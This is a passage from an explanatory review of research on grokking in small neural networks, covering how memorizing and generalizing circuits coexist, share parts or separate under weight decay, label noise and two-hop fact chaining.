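Grokking therefore doesn't require the total weight norm to fall. This is consistent with the idea of efficiency, which concerns the logit a circuit produces relative to its weights. Prieto and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, in certain networks, gradient descent without weight decay keeps increasing the correct answer's lead relative to the size of the weights. This is close to the weaker preference that Varma and colleagues had suggested, though rounding errors can stop the increase early. But without weight decay to shrink it, some of the memorizing circuit could remain in a network with high test accuracy.

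Generalization may also be less likely to last without weight decay. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that grokked without weight decay and later lost their ability to generalize, while their weights kept growing. In an otherwise identical experiment with slight weight decay, test accuracy stayed at its peak.

### Is weight norm the right measure?

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) make the sharpest criticism in *When Data Falls Short*. They say their experiments refute the link between grokking and a cleanup driven by weight decay. They first trained a transformer to add and subtract modulo 113, then trained a second one on the same operations modulo 107 to match both the correct answers and the first network's output probabilities. With 20% of the modulo-107 table, the second network generalized quickly, with or without weight decay, and its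 weight norm rose. Without the first network's probabilities to match, it didn't generalize in 30,000 steps.

The result supports Prieto's conclusion about the total weight norm, but it is weaker evidence against a critical size, partly because the teacher's probabilities give the second network information about the rule that isn't in the answers. We therefore can't infer how many examples a network needs without a teacher from how many it needs with one.

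It is also doubtful that 20% of the table, about 2,290 sums, was below the critical size. Varma and colleagues used fewer sums in all of their semi-grokking runs, and some of those networks still generalized fully after millions of epochs. The networks without a teacher may have needed much longer.

Other studies find that the weight norm matters mainly for the timing of grokking. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), 14 of 20 runs had a substantial delay between memorization and generalization, and the norm was lower after the delay in all 14. The norm at memorization didn't predict the length of the delay (rank correlation 0.06), but networks whose norm fell faster grokked sooner. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) tested the norm's effect by holding it at different fixed values during training. The value changed how fast the network grokked,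 but there was no sharp threshold at which grokking became possible.

The delay also depends on the network's internal representations, not only on its norm. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026), researchers added a training pressure that pushed the network's internal vectors toward the structure of the task. This made generalization up to 2.75 times faster, while equally strong pressure toward a wrong structure prevented it. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) compared networks with matched norms and found that a change in their internal representations predicted the onset of generalization better than a change in norm did.

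These findings can fit with Varma's theory of circuit efficiency, which mostly concerns where training ends up if it continues long enough and leaves open why the generalizing circuit takes so long to develop. The time needed to form good representations could explain the delay, while the circuits' relative efficiency explains why a network that already has those representations can still ungrok.

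A different refinement replaces the weight norm itself. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) measures a solution's complexity by its local learning coefficient, which is lower when there are more ways to change the weights without making the fit worse. If two solutions fit the training data about equally well, the advantage of the simpler one is approximately

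(difference in coefficients) × log n

where n is the number of training examples. The simpler solution therefore becomes more favored as the dataset grows, as in Varma's theory, but without any appeal to weight decay. The formula describes ideal Bayesian learning, which weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it explains the data. Gradient descent follows a single path through those settings and may never reach the favored one.

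## Can both circuits survive to the end of training?

In most of the networks described so far, the stored answers agreed with the rule, so training could discard them without getting any example wrong. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) made some of the training answers wrong, as Power and colleagues had, so a network needed stored exceptions as well as the rule to do well on both training and unseen sums.

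Their standard network adds two numbers modulo 97 using a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, each of which squares its input. In the main experiment, the researchers trained it on half of the 9,409 possible sums and gave 35% of those sums, about 1,650, random answers. They used no weight decay or other regularization to discourage overfitting. The network finished with nearly 100% accuracy on the training set, including the sums with random answers, and nearly 100% on unseen sums.

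This network is simple enough that one can recognize the rule in individual neurons.

### Recognizing a neuron that follows the rule

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, derived a set of weights with which such a network adds correctly. Each neuron turns the numbers *a* and *b* into two waves, adds them and squares the result:

[cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)]²

As on the dial described earlier, w sets the frequency. The angles φ and ψ are random and differ from neuron to neuron. Squaring multiplies the two waves together, which produces the term cos(w(a+b) + φ + ψ). The neuron's output weight for each candidate answer *c* is cos(wc + φ + ψ), and multiplying that by the previous term gives

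½ cos(w(a+b−c)) + ½ cos(w(a+b+c) + 2φ + 2ψ)

The first part contains no random angle, so it adds up across neurons, and it is largest when *c* is the correct answer. The second part and all the other terms from the squaring contain a random angle, so they nearly cancel when there are many neurons.

Gromov found that training arrives at nearly the same weights. A neuron that takes part in the rule should therefore have wave-shaped weights, and Doshi and colleagues detect these with the inverse participation ratio (IPR). For a list of weights x, let x̃ⱼ be the strength of wave j in its Fourier transform. Then

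IPR(x) = Σⱼ |x̃ⱼ|⁴ / (Σⱼ |x̃ⱼ|²)²

The ratio is 1 if the weights form a single wave and 1/*n* if their strength is spread equally over *n* waves, so weights without a periodic pattern score close to zero. A neuron's overall ratio is the average of the ratios for its three lists of weights, one for each of the two input numbers and one for the answers.

To fit together, the three waves must share a frequency and have the right angles, and a high ratio doesn't guarantee this. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) checked both conditions in a similar network. Among strongly periodic neurons, the frequencies always matched and the angles satisfied the required relation almost perfectly (correlation of at least 0.996), regardless of how many training answers were wrong.

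### From coexistence to forgetting

Doshi and colleagues varied the amount of training data, the share of wrong answers and the type and strength of regularization. They sorted the resulting networks into six phases by their accuracy. With 35% wrong answers, the boundaries are as follows:

| Phase | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Typical conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | at least 90% | at least 90% | no regularization |
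| Partial inversion | 70–90% | at least 90% | moderate weight decay, or no regularization and plenty of data |
| Full inversion | below 70% | at least 90% | strong weight decay |
| Memorization | at least 90% | below 90% | too little data or too many wrong answers |
| Forgetting | below 90% | below 90%, after an earlier rise | extreme weight decay |
| Confusion | below 90% | below 90% throughout | extreme dropout (described below) |

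"Inversion" means test accuracy is higher than training accuracy. A fully inverted network gives the true answer even to sums that were given wrong answers in the training data. Those true answers count as errors, so its training accuracy settles near 65%.

The fixed 90% cutoffs work poorly when few of the training answers are wrong. If 5% are wrong, a network that memorized none of them would still reach 95% training accuracy and count as a case of coexistence.

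A network trained on half the table, with 35% of the answers wrong, ended in coexistence with a weight decay of 0, partial inversion with 5, full inversion with 15 and forgetting with 20. Networks that end in full inversion first reach high training and test accuracy. Then they lose the stored answers, and training accuracy drops suddenly. Whether both circuits survive can therefore depend on when training stops. In the forgetting phase, the network also learns the rule, but weight decay keeps shrinking the weights toward zero until both accuracies fall to chance.

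### Removing neurons from either end

In the coexistence phase, the neurons fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low. To see whether the groups had different functions, the researchers deleted neurons one at a time from the network trained without regularization.

When they started with the lowest ratios, accuracy on the wrongly labeled sums fell steadily, while accuracy on unseen sums and correctly labeled training sums stayed high. When they started with the highest, accuracy on unseen sums fell, but the network kept producing the stored wrong answers.

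Together, the experiments show that the network can lose either ability and keep the other, as one would expect if the two circuits used largely separate neurons. The first result alone could mean that stored exceptions are more fragile than the rule, so that any damage destroys them first. But deleting high-ratio neurons destroyed the rule first, which contradicts that explanation.

The separation is less clean in the loss than in the accuracy. Without weight decay, the low-ratio neurons also help cancel the unwanted terms left over from squaring. These terms are usually too small to change the top answer, but they affect the logits and therefore the loss.

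The two circuits also run on the same input. Doshi and colleagues plotted the logits for four wrongly labeled sums at each of three strengths of weight decay, and found peaks at both the true answer and the stored wrong one. The wrong answer's peak was higher without weight decay, about equal at a weight decay of 5, and far lower at 15. So the network applied the rule even to wrongly labeled sums, where a stored answer could outweigh it.

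Conversely, in the partially inverted network, deleting high-ratio neurons raised accuracy on the wrongly labeled sums. The network still stored some wrong answers, but they had no visible effect until the deletions weakened the rule.

### Weight decay, dropout and batch normalization

Weight decay increased the proportion of high-ratio neurons, and in full inversion almost no low-ratio neurons remained. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons at each training step, had a similar effect. The researchers attribute this to the rule's redundancy, which stored answers lack. The rule needs only 49 frequencies, so 500 neurons can hold about ten copies of each, and the network can lose some of them without much harm.

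Doshi and colleagues say that both methods convert memorizing neurons into generalizing ones. But they compared neurons across separately trained networks, so their evidence shows that the mix of neurons changed but not whether individual neurons switched roles.

Batch normalization, by contrast, standardizes each neuron's output across a batch of examples and then multiplies it by a learned factor. The researchers tested it with 65% of the table as training data and 20% wrong answers. The distribution of ratios was about the same with and without batch normalization, but the learned factors were larger for high-ratio neurons than for low-ratio ones. The low-ratio neurons persisted even in full inversion, with their output scaled down.

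A network like this can answer every sum correctly and still contain its memorizing circuit. Its accuracy would be the same as if weight decay had removed the circuit. Changing the learned factors might bring the stored answers back, though the researchers showed this only in the network with moderate weight decay. Some of the improvement also came from training on small batches, which favored the rule even without normalization.

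These effects don't carry over fully to other designs. In one-layer transformers and networks with two hidden layers, full inversion required weight decay. Dropout mostly led to confusion, and batch normalization left the deeper networks in the coexistence phase.

### When the rule is the hidden circuit

A network that looks as if it has only memorized can also contain much of the rule. In the ReLU networks studied in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, accuracy on unseen sums fell from over 99.9% with clean data to under 1% when 30% of the training answers were wrong. But the average periodicity of the neurons declined only gradually, and some rule-following neurons remained.

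Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, showed that such a rule can be recovered. They trained ReLU networks of different sizes on addition modulo 113, then deleted all but the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights. Even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, the filtered network could reach nearly perfect accuracy on unseen sums. The deleted frequencies alone mostly reproduced the wrong answers.

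In another test, replacing ReLU with squaring after training maintained or improved accuracy on unseen sums, but the network reproduced fewer of the wrong answers it had memorized. Evidently the memorized answers, unlike the rule, depended on the exact shape of ReLU.

Deleting whole neurons helped much less than filtering frequencies. Many neurons in these networks apparently contributed to both circuits, so the clean division that Doshi and colleagues found doesn't occur in every network.

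Once Liu and Lu's networks were large enough to store all the wrong answers, making them larger generally improved accuracy on unseen sums or left it unchanged. With stronger weight decay, the networks had to be larger to store all the wrong answers. Some designs can't store them all, however large the network is. For example, a network that uses the same weights for both input numbers can't distinguish 3 + 5 from 5 + 3, so it can't learn a different wrong answer for each.

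*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) explains mathematically how a network can store exceptions and still learn the rule. In the paper's setup, each input is a list of *d* random numbers. A hidden linear rule labels most inputs +1 or −1, and the remaining inputs, called "facts," get random labels. No strength of regularization lets a purely linear model do well on both the rule and the facts.

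Kernel regression, which makes predictions from an input's similarity to each training example, can do much better. One similarity function they use is

K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

where ρ is the overlap between two inputs and the coefficients μ₁ and μ⋆ set the strengths of the two terms. The overlap of an input with itself is about 1. If d is 10,000, two unrelated inputs typically have an overlap of about 0.01 in size, and its square is only 0.0001. The second term therefore matters almost exclusively when the model sees a training example again. It can store that example's label with very little effect on new inputs, while the first term carries the rule.

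Sums in an addition table overlap much more, because every number appears in many of them. This overlap may be one reason stored answers interfered with unseen sums before cleanup in the network Nanda and colleagues studied.

### Stored answers that agree with the rule

When a sum is wrongly labeled, the rule can't produce its label, so the training examples keep reinforcing the stored answer against weight decay. A stored answer that agrees with the rule is redundant and doesn't get this reinforcement. The survival of exceptions is therefore weak evidence that redundant answers survive too.

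Few memorizing neurons seem to remain when a network is trained with weight decay and only correct answers. Doshi and colleagues found that the ratios shifted to high values as a network grokked under these conditions. In *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), a network trained with weight decay to add four numbers modulo 11 also ended up with periodic neurons.

Without weight decay, it is less clear whether both circuits survive. Gromov's networks grokked under plain gradient descent with no regularization, and their weights came close to the ideal waves, but the angles fit less exactly than in networks trained with AdamW, a more elaborate training method. The looser fit could come from leftover memorization or from an imperfect version of the rule.

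Liu and Lu also applied their filter to networks trained only on correct answers. Accuracy on unseen sums generally rose, especially in large networks, even though these networks had been trained with slight weight decay. Something in them was interfering with the rule, although they needed only the rule to fit their training examples. The interference may have come from stored answers, but it could also have come from remnants of the random starting weights.

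The pruning experiments by Doshi and colleagues give more direct evidence. In the partially inverted network, deleting high-ratio neurons lowered accuracy on unseen sums but not on correctly labeled training sums. The rule treats both kinds of sum alike, so the difference suggests that the network had also stored correct answers. In the network without weight decay, pruning lowered accuracy on correctly labeled training sums before wrongly labeled ones, which suggests that the correct answers were stored less strongly.

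However, both networks had to store wrong answers, and the neurons that stored them may also have stored some correct ones. A cleaner test would use a network trained without weight decay on correct answers only. Researchers could delete the rule's frequencies, as Nanda and colleagues did for the excluded loss, and compare accuracy on training sums with accuracy on unseen ones. If the network still did better on the training sums, it would have kept stored answers that it no longer needed.

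## Do the two circuits share parts?

In the network that Doshi and colleagues pruned, the rule and the stored exceptions used largely separate neurons. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), Du, Mondorf and colleagues found that memorization and generalization were much more closely connected in small transformers that learned ordinary addition and two-hop questions from data with a few wrong answers. When these networks reproduced a memorized wrong answer, they still did at least part of the computation that leads to the right one.

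### Two tasks with a few wrong answers

In the addition task, the network added two numbers between 1,000 and 4,999, which it received digit by digit. The researchers trained it on 40,000 sums and held out another 10,000. In the main experiments, they gave 2,000 of the training sums (5%) random wrong answers. Each wrong answer differed from the true one in every digit, so the network couldn't get any part of it by adding. The transformer had four layers, four attention heads per layer and vectors of 256 numbers.

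The two-hop task used invented people in three groups of 20. Atomic facts linked the groups, 400 from the first to the second and another 400 from the second to the third. The network saw each fact in five wordings. These facts combine into 8,000 questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The researchers trained on 6,400 of them, 320 with wrong answers, and held out the rest. This task needed a deeper network of eight layers. A four-layer network trained with 10% wrong answers answered only 68% of held-out questions correctly.

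By the end of training, both networks reproduced nearly all their training answers, right and wrong, and were nearly perfect on held-out examples.

### The rule comes first

By step 4,000, the addition network gave the true answer to almost all of the wrongly labeled sums, although it had never seen those answers in training. It began to memorize the wrong labels only after step 5,000. For example, a network at the earlier stage answers 5485 for 3012 + 2473, and later it switches to 7143, the label in the training set. The two-hop network learned in the same order, though it never gave the true answer to all of the wrongly labeled questions.

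This order is the reverse of grokking, and Du and colleagues don't claim it is usual. A likely reason is how they wrote the numbers. The modular arithmetic networks had to learn how arbitrary symbols relate, whereas here the first digit of a sum depends mostly on the two leading digits, which form only 16 possible pairs. Each pair appears in about 2,500 training sums, nearly all with correct answers, so the network gets plenty of evidence for the rule before it has fitted any single exception.

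The researchers focused on the first digit of the answer because the rest largely follows from it. When they supplied the correct first digit of a wrongly labeled sum, the trained network completed the true answer almost perfectly, even though it had memorized the wrong one.

### Switching or overriding?

Du and colleagues considered two ways a network could produce a memorized wrong answer. It might skip the addition and retrieve the stored answer directly, in which case the two circuits would serve different inputs. Or it might add as usual and override the result in a later layer, which would mean both circuits run on the same input.

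The logit lens results support overriding. At the third of the four layers (layer 2, counting from 0), the lens decoded the true first digit on about 50% of the wrongly labeled sums and the stored wrong digit on about 10%. At the last layer, it decoded the true digit on almost none of them and the stored digit on almost all.

Layer 2 may contain only a rough sum without the carry, so the 50% accuracy doesn't show that the network had finished adding. A simple linear model that uses only the leading digits would also get about half of the first digits right. But even a rough sum is evidence against switching, because a network that skipped the addition would not need to compute one.

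A linear probe at layer 5 of the eight-layer network identified the true answer to more than 30% of the wrongly labeled two-hop questions, compared with 5% by chance. The researchers tested each probe on a fifth of the examples, only 64 questions here, but the gap is too large to be a sampling accident. Probes could identify the stored wrong answers starting at layer 4, and the correct answers to held-out questions starting at layer 2.

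The experiment with the supplied first digit is less decisive. It shows that the network can still add these numbers, but the extra digit changes the input, which might cause a network that switches between mechanisms to switch back.

The researchers also trained a larger network on the addition task, using the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model with about half a billion weights, but starting from random weights. Using the logit lens, they again found the true digit in earlier layers and the stored one in later layers. This extends the finding to a larger network, but they did not test one that had already learned from ordinary text.

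Doshi and colleagues' logit plots had already shown that the network applies the rule to wrongly labeled sums, so both studies show that the two circuits are active on the same input. The studies differ on whether the circuits use the same parts.

### Measuring the overlap

To find each circuit's parts, Du and colleagues used edge attribution patching, which estimates how much the answer's logit would change if one connection between two components carried the value it has on a different question. They kept enough of the connections with the largest estimated effects for the resulting circuit to recover a chosen share of the logit difference between the two questions. They did this with held-out examples to find the generalizing circuit, and with wrongly labeled training examples to find the memorizing one.

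The percentages of connections in each region of their diagrams give the sizes of the circuits and their overlap:

| Task | Logit difference recovered | Generalizing circuit, share of all connections | Memorizing circuit, share of all connections | Part of the generalizing circuit also in the memorizing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop | 90% | 7% | 6% | 63% |
| Two-hop | 97% | 10% | 15% | 84% |
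| Two-hop | 99% | 19% | 37% | 95% |
| Addition | 90% | 24% | 64% | 97% |
| Addition | 99% | 59% | 75% | 99% |

In the 99% circuits for two-hop questions, the memorizing circuit contains almost the whole generalizing circuit, whereas a random selection of the same size would contain only 37% of it. The researchers conclude that memorization builds on the generalizing circuit. This conclusion fits the 99% circuits better than the smaller 90% circuits, where more than a third of the generalizing circuit lies outside the memorizing one. The figures for addition are less informative, because a circuit with 64% to 75% of all connections will overlap heavily with almost any other circuit.

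Shared connections could also carry separate information for each circuit. A stronger test is to remove something used only to compute the rule and check whether recall of the memorized answers becomes less accurate.

### Removing the bridge entity

Suppose Adam's mentor is Drew and Drew has a crush on Helen, but the training set wrongly lists Karen as the answer to "Who does Adam's mentor have a crush on?" To work out that the answer is Helen, the network must first identify Drew. It could memorize the wrong answer without that step, by linking Karen directly to the words of the question.

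Du and colleagues trained a probe to identify the bridge entity from a layer's vectors, then deleted the directions that the probe used. They repeated this up to three times, until a new probe was right less than 10% of the time. Then they let the network continue from the edited vectors. The edit substantially reduced the probability of the stored wrong answers, especially at layer 2, but it reduced the probability of correct answers to held-out questions even more.

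For comparison, they also deleted a random direction and the average direction of the bridge entities. These controls are rather weak because each removes only one direction, while a probe that distinguishes 20 people can use up to 20 directions in every round. Some of the damage may come from deleting more of the vector. Deleting an equal number of random directions would test this.

If the result holds, a memorized answer doesn't have to come from the direct route. These networks retrieved stored wrong answers partly by finding the bridge entity first. So when deleting a bridge entity makes a language model answer incorrectly, the model may have been chaining two facts, or it may have been using the bridge entity as a cue for a stored answer. Replacing the bridge entity, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas, is more informative, because a stored answer to the Dallas question could hardly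 have produced Sacramento.

### Small changes to existing neurons

The stored answers depended on the bridge entity less than the rule did, which suggests that the network also used other cues to recall them. To test this, the researchers disabled important attention heads by making each token attend only to itself. In the two-hop network, these heads read the person and the two relations in the question. Disabling any of them (two that read the same relation had to be disabled together) badly damaged performance on held-out questions but hurt recall of the stored answers less. The memorizing circuit apparently combines several partial cues and can often produce the answer without one of them.

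The addition network had one pair of heads that read the thousands digits and another that read the hundreds digits. Disabling the thousands pair hurt the rule more than the stored answers. Disabling the hundreds pair hurt the stored answers about as much as disabling the thousands pair did, but hardly affected the rule. This makes sense because the hundreds digits affect the first digit of a true sum only through a carry. A stored answer belongs to one pair of numbers, and any digit can help identify that pair. The two circuits therefore overlap only partly.

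Du and colleagues compared individual neurons in the finished addition network with the same neurons in a copy saved at step 1,000, when the network still gave the true answers. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The finished network had memorized 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, whose true sum is 7564. At step 1,000, the neuron's activation on this example was 2.07, as expected for a sum in its range. In the finished network it was only 0.18, although the neuron's overall pattern had changed little.

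The researchers call such changes "outlier heuristics." The neuron still responds to a range of sums, but the network suppresses it for one particular example. Together, many of these small changes could switch the answer from the true sum to the stored one.

To check that these changes matter, the researchers ran the finished network but replaced all the neuron activations in one layer with those from training step 1,000. In the higher layers, this sharply reduced recall of the stored answers but barely changed performance on held-out sums. In the lower layers, even substituting activations from an unrelated example did little harm. The exceptions therefore depend mainly on small adjustments to higher-layer neurons that the network also uses to apply the rule.

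### Why were the neurons separable in modular addition?

The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to one cause.

| | Doshi and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | addition modulo 97, with numbers as arbitrary symbols | four-digit addition and two-hop questions |
| Network | one hidden layer of 500 neurons that square their input | transformers with four or eight layers |
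| Wrong answers in the main experiment | 35% | 5% |
| Usual order of learning | stored answers, then the rule | the rule, then wrong answers |
| Main evidence on shared parts | deleting whole neurons, ranked by periodicity | tracing connections, deleting information, replacing activations |

Depth probably explains part of it. In a network with one hidden layer, every neuron receives the input directly and adds its output directly to the logits. No neuron can use another's output, so a stored answer can't build on an intermediate step of the rule, as it can in a transformer with several layers. Doshi and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers and deeper networks, but in those they measured only how periodic the weights were. They didn't delete neurons to test whether one ability could be removed without the other.

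But a lack of depth wouldn't stop two circuits from using the same neurons, as they did in the modular addition networks that Liu and Lu trained. Those networks used ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, instead of squaring them. Squaring allows an unusually tidy version of the rule, which may be why the rule was so easy to separate from the stored answers. Nobody has tested this by training networks that differ only in this function and deleting neurons from both.

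Overlap evidently doesn't require a low share of wrong answers, even though a low share might seem to encourage sharing because a few exceptions need only small adjustments. Du and colleagues got similar results for addition with 2%, 5% and 10% wrong answers, and Liu and Lu found entanglement in experiments that went up to about 80%.

The order of learning is a more promising explanation. If a network already has the rule when it starts to fit the exceptions, adjusting existing neurons may require smaller weight changes than building a separate store. Du and colleagues attribute their results to a general tendency of training to reuse existing structures, but they didn't test whether reversing the order would separate the circuits. One could also reverse the order in modular addition by training a network on correct answers until it groks, then adding wrong ones and checking whether the network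 still memorizes them in separate neurons.

Spare capacity could matter too. Du and colleagues chose the smallest networks they tried that could both memorize and generalize well, so these networks may have had little room for a separate store. Width seemed especially important: an addition network with eight layers and vectors of 128 numbers couldn't store all the wrong answers, while one with four layers and vectors of 256 numbers could. Their half-billion-weight network had much more room, but they only repeated the logit lens reading on it and didn't measure overlap. In modular addition, Doshi and colleagues trained networks with up to 10,000 neurons and found that the number needed for the rule grew more slowly than the size of the network. Larger networks therefore had more spare neurons that could have stored exceptions.

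Deleting the rule's neurons left the stored wrong answers intact in modular addition, but deleting the bridge entity damaged them in the two-hop network. Both experiments tested whether memorization depends on the rule, and they gave opposite results. Their different methods might exaggerate the contrast but are unlikely to explain all of it.

### Separating memorization in larger networks

Studies of larger models suggest that whether the two circuits share parts depends on what the network memorizes. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained language models on 20,000 short stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. In a second experiment, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. One method of finding and deleting the neurons responsible for memorization removed the random strings with little damage to the model's general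 ability, but it worked poorly on the ordinary stories.

This matters for stored answers that agree with the rule. An ordinary story resembles the rest of what the model learns, so the model can store much of it using features it already has. The researchers proved that in a simplified linear network, gradient descent doesn't reach the solution that stores repeated text separately, because reusing existing features takes smaller weights. The same preference for small weights that can remove a memorizing circuit during grokking may also lead a network to memorize using its general-purpose features.

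Ghosal and colleagues also tried to force a separation by letting repeated text update one set of neurons and all other text update another. The model generalized worse, and deleting the memorization neurons made it worse still, because the other neurons had come to depend on them. They got better results when each repeated text activated its own small set of neurons while the shared neurons learned from all text. In models with up to 1.7 billion weights, deleting the text-specific neurons removed over half of the model's advantage on repeated stories compared with unseen ones. General performance matched that of ordinary training. The two circuits therefore don't have to overlap, even if standard training tends to make them.

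The location of memorization also varies. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* that the lower layers of Pythia, a family of open language models, were the most involved in memorizing and forgetting text. In the four-digit addition network, the exceptions depended mainly on the higher layers. The two findings don't conflict, because reciting a passage and overriding a sum are very different tasks. Eichin and colleagues could also remove memorization by changing a small set of influential weights, though those weights may have had other functions.

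Two circuits can share neurons and still be separable by the directions they use in the weight matrices. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split weight matrices into directions, each of which can involve many neurons. They ranked the directions by how sharply the loss would rise, on average over many examples, if the weights moved along them. Directions that matter for many examples rank high, while a direction that matters for only one memorized example ranks low because the other examples dilute its effect on the average.

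Researchers trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its training images, then deleted low-ranking directions from two of its layers. Before the edit, the network gave the random label it was trained on for 81.6% of the mislabeled images and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%, and its accuracy on held-out images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The edited network was thus almost as accurate on the mislabeled images as on new ones. One would expect this if the memorized labels had been overriding correct answers, but it doesn't prove that the original network was computing those answers.

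A similar edit to OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, cut exact recitation of memorized training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. The edited model's scores were 95% to 106% of the original's on logical reasoning, but only 74% to 86% on factual questions asked without a source text and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it reasoned exactly as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

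The damage to factual recall was also greater for rarer facts. Accuracy on relations common in training text, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on companies and their chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original. Atomic facts, especially rare ones, seem to depend on some of the same weight directions as memorized text. An edit meant to delete memorized answers to two-hop questions could therefore also delete the facts that the compositional route needs.

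## How do the two routes develop when a transformer learns to chain two facts?

Du and colleagues studied a two-hop network that learned to chain facts first and stored its exceptions later. Wang and colleagues used a much larger set of invented facts, with no contradictions, and found nearly the reverse order. Their network first answered its two-hop training questions by what appears to be the direct route, and developed a compositional route only during much longer training.

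### The training questions

Wang and colleagues invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations. They gave each entity 20 of the relations and used each relation to link it to another entity chosen at random, which makes 40,000 atomic facts. The network learned all of them, but the two-hop questions in its training set used only 38,000. Below, those are called the familiar facts and the other 2,000 the reserved facts.

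Every entity and every relation was a single token, so an atomic question would be "Dallas, state" and a two-hop question would be "Dallas, state, capital". The network had to predict the missing entity at the last token. It was an ordinary transformer with eight layers and vectors of 768 numbers, trained with a weight decay of 0.1.

The experiments varied the inferred/atomic ratio φ, the number of two-hop questions in the training set divided by the number of familiar facts. Each question uses one familiar fact as its first hop and another as its second, so on average a familiar fact is the first hop in φ training questions and the second hop in φ more. At φ = 7.2, there are 273,600 two-hop training questions.

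### How φ affects the delay

At a ratio of φ = 7.2, the network answered over 99% of its training questions correctly after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on unseen combinations of familiar facts had not yet exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy became almost perfect only after about 50 times as many steps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the experiment at the same ratio in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* and saw the same long delay.

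At φ = 18, there was hardly any delay. The network reached 96.7% on unseen combinations before it had finished fitting the training questions.

A higher φ also means a larger training set, so Wang and colleagues ran a second experiment, keeping φ at 9 and changing the number of entities. The gap between learning the training questions and generalizing stayed about the same when counted in epochs. They concluded that grokking depends on a critical data distribution rather than the critical dataset size that earlier work had proposed.

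This departs less from the earlier theory than it seems to. Unlike the rule for modular addition, chaining facts requires storing the facts, so the compositional route needs more storage as the number of entities grows. Doubling the number of entities roughly doubles what each route must store, and the critical dataset size should double too. The ratio at which the two routes need equal storage would then stay the same.

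The experiments also leave open whether what matters is φ or the share of possible two-hop questions that appear in training. A familiar fact can be followed by about 19 others, so there are roughly 720,000 possible two-hop questions. The training set contains about 38% of them at φ = 7.2 and 95% at φ = 18. Since every entity always had 20 relations, φ and this share rose together, and changing the number of entities affected neither. Giving each entity more relations while keeping φ fixed could separate their effects.

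### The circuit after training

Wang and colleagues traced the trained network's computation on 300 training questions at φ = 9. In terms of the Dallas example, it works like this:

1. The lower layers look up "Dallas, state" and store Texas in the vector at the "state" token by layer 5.
2. Meanwhile, the vector at the "capital" token continues to represent the relation "capital", without yet combining it with anything.
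3. The upper layers bring Texas to the last token, combine it with "capital" and produce Austin.

The researchers found these steps with the logit lens and a version of activation patching. To test the vector at the "state" token, they replaced it with the vector from a question with a different first relation and a different answer. They measured causal strength as the share of questions on which this changed the top answer.

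When the network had just fitted its training questions, replacing the layer-5 vector at the first relation rarely changed the answer, so the network evidently didn't need that vector. During grokking, the replacement changed the answer steadily more often. Wang and colleagues infer from this that before grokking the network was "very likely mostly memorizing" its two-hop answers by linking the three tokens of the question directly to the answer.

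If causal strength is 50% halfway through grokking, the network might be using one route for half of the questions and the other route for the rest, or it might be using both routes about equally on every question. The top answer alone isn't enough to tell which is happening.

The logit lens showed the bridge entity ranking high in the layer-5 vector from the start of grokking, when replacing that vector had little effect. During grokking, the second relation became easier to read at the last token. Wang and colleagues take this change and the growing effect of replacing the layer-5 vector as signs that the upper layers were gradually learning the second hop.

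### Why the bridge entity is readable before the network uses it

The explanation is that a token's vector in these transformers can depend on the tokens before it but not on those after it. The vector at the "state" token therefore depends only on "Dallas, state", whether or not "capital" follows. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* that this makes the vector identical in the atomic question and the two-hop question. The network needs Texas at that position to answer the atomic question, so Texas can be readable there even if the network answers the two-hop question entirely by the direct route.

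Ye and colleagues measured the difference in a similar network. During the memorization phase, the logit lens already decoded the correct bridge entity from the layer-5 vector in 92.1% of cases. They also inserted this vector into a question with a different second relation, and counted a success only if the network gave the correct answer for the inserted bridge entity and the new relation. For example, inserting the vector for Texas into a question that ends in "governor" should produce the governor of Texas. This test is stricter than checking whether the answer changes, because an edit that merely disrupts the network doesn't count. The success rate was negligible during memorization and rose only once the network generalized.

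So a vector can be readable as Texas even when the network can't use it as Texas. Zhang and colleagues tested one possible reason, that an entity's vector differs depending on which fact it comes from. They took a bridge entity's vector from one atomic fact and inserted it into a two-hop question that reaches the same entity through a different fact. In the Texas example, this would mean replacing the vector reached from Dallas with the one reached from Houston, and the answer should still be Austin. Early in training, this swap usually failed. Its success rate rose together with accuracy on unseen combinations, as vectors for the same entity became more alike.

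This convergence matters because the upper layers can learn "Texas, capital" from questions about Dallas and apply it to Houston only if both cities lead to a similar vector for Texas. Ye and colleagues add that convergence isn't enough by itself. In larger networks and with three-hop questions, the vectors converged early but accuracy on unseen questions rose only gradually, because the network still had to learn how to use them.

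### Counting the stored facts

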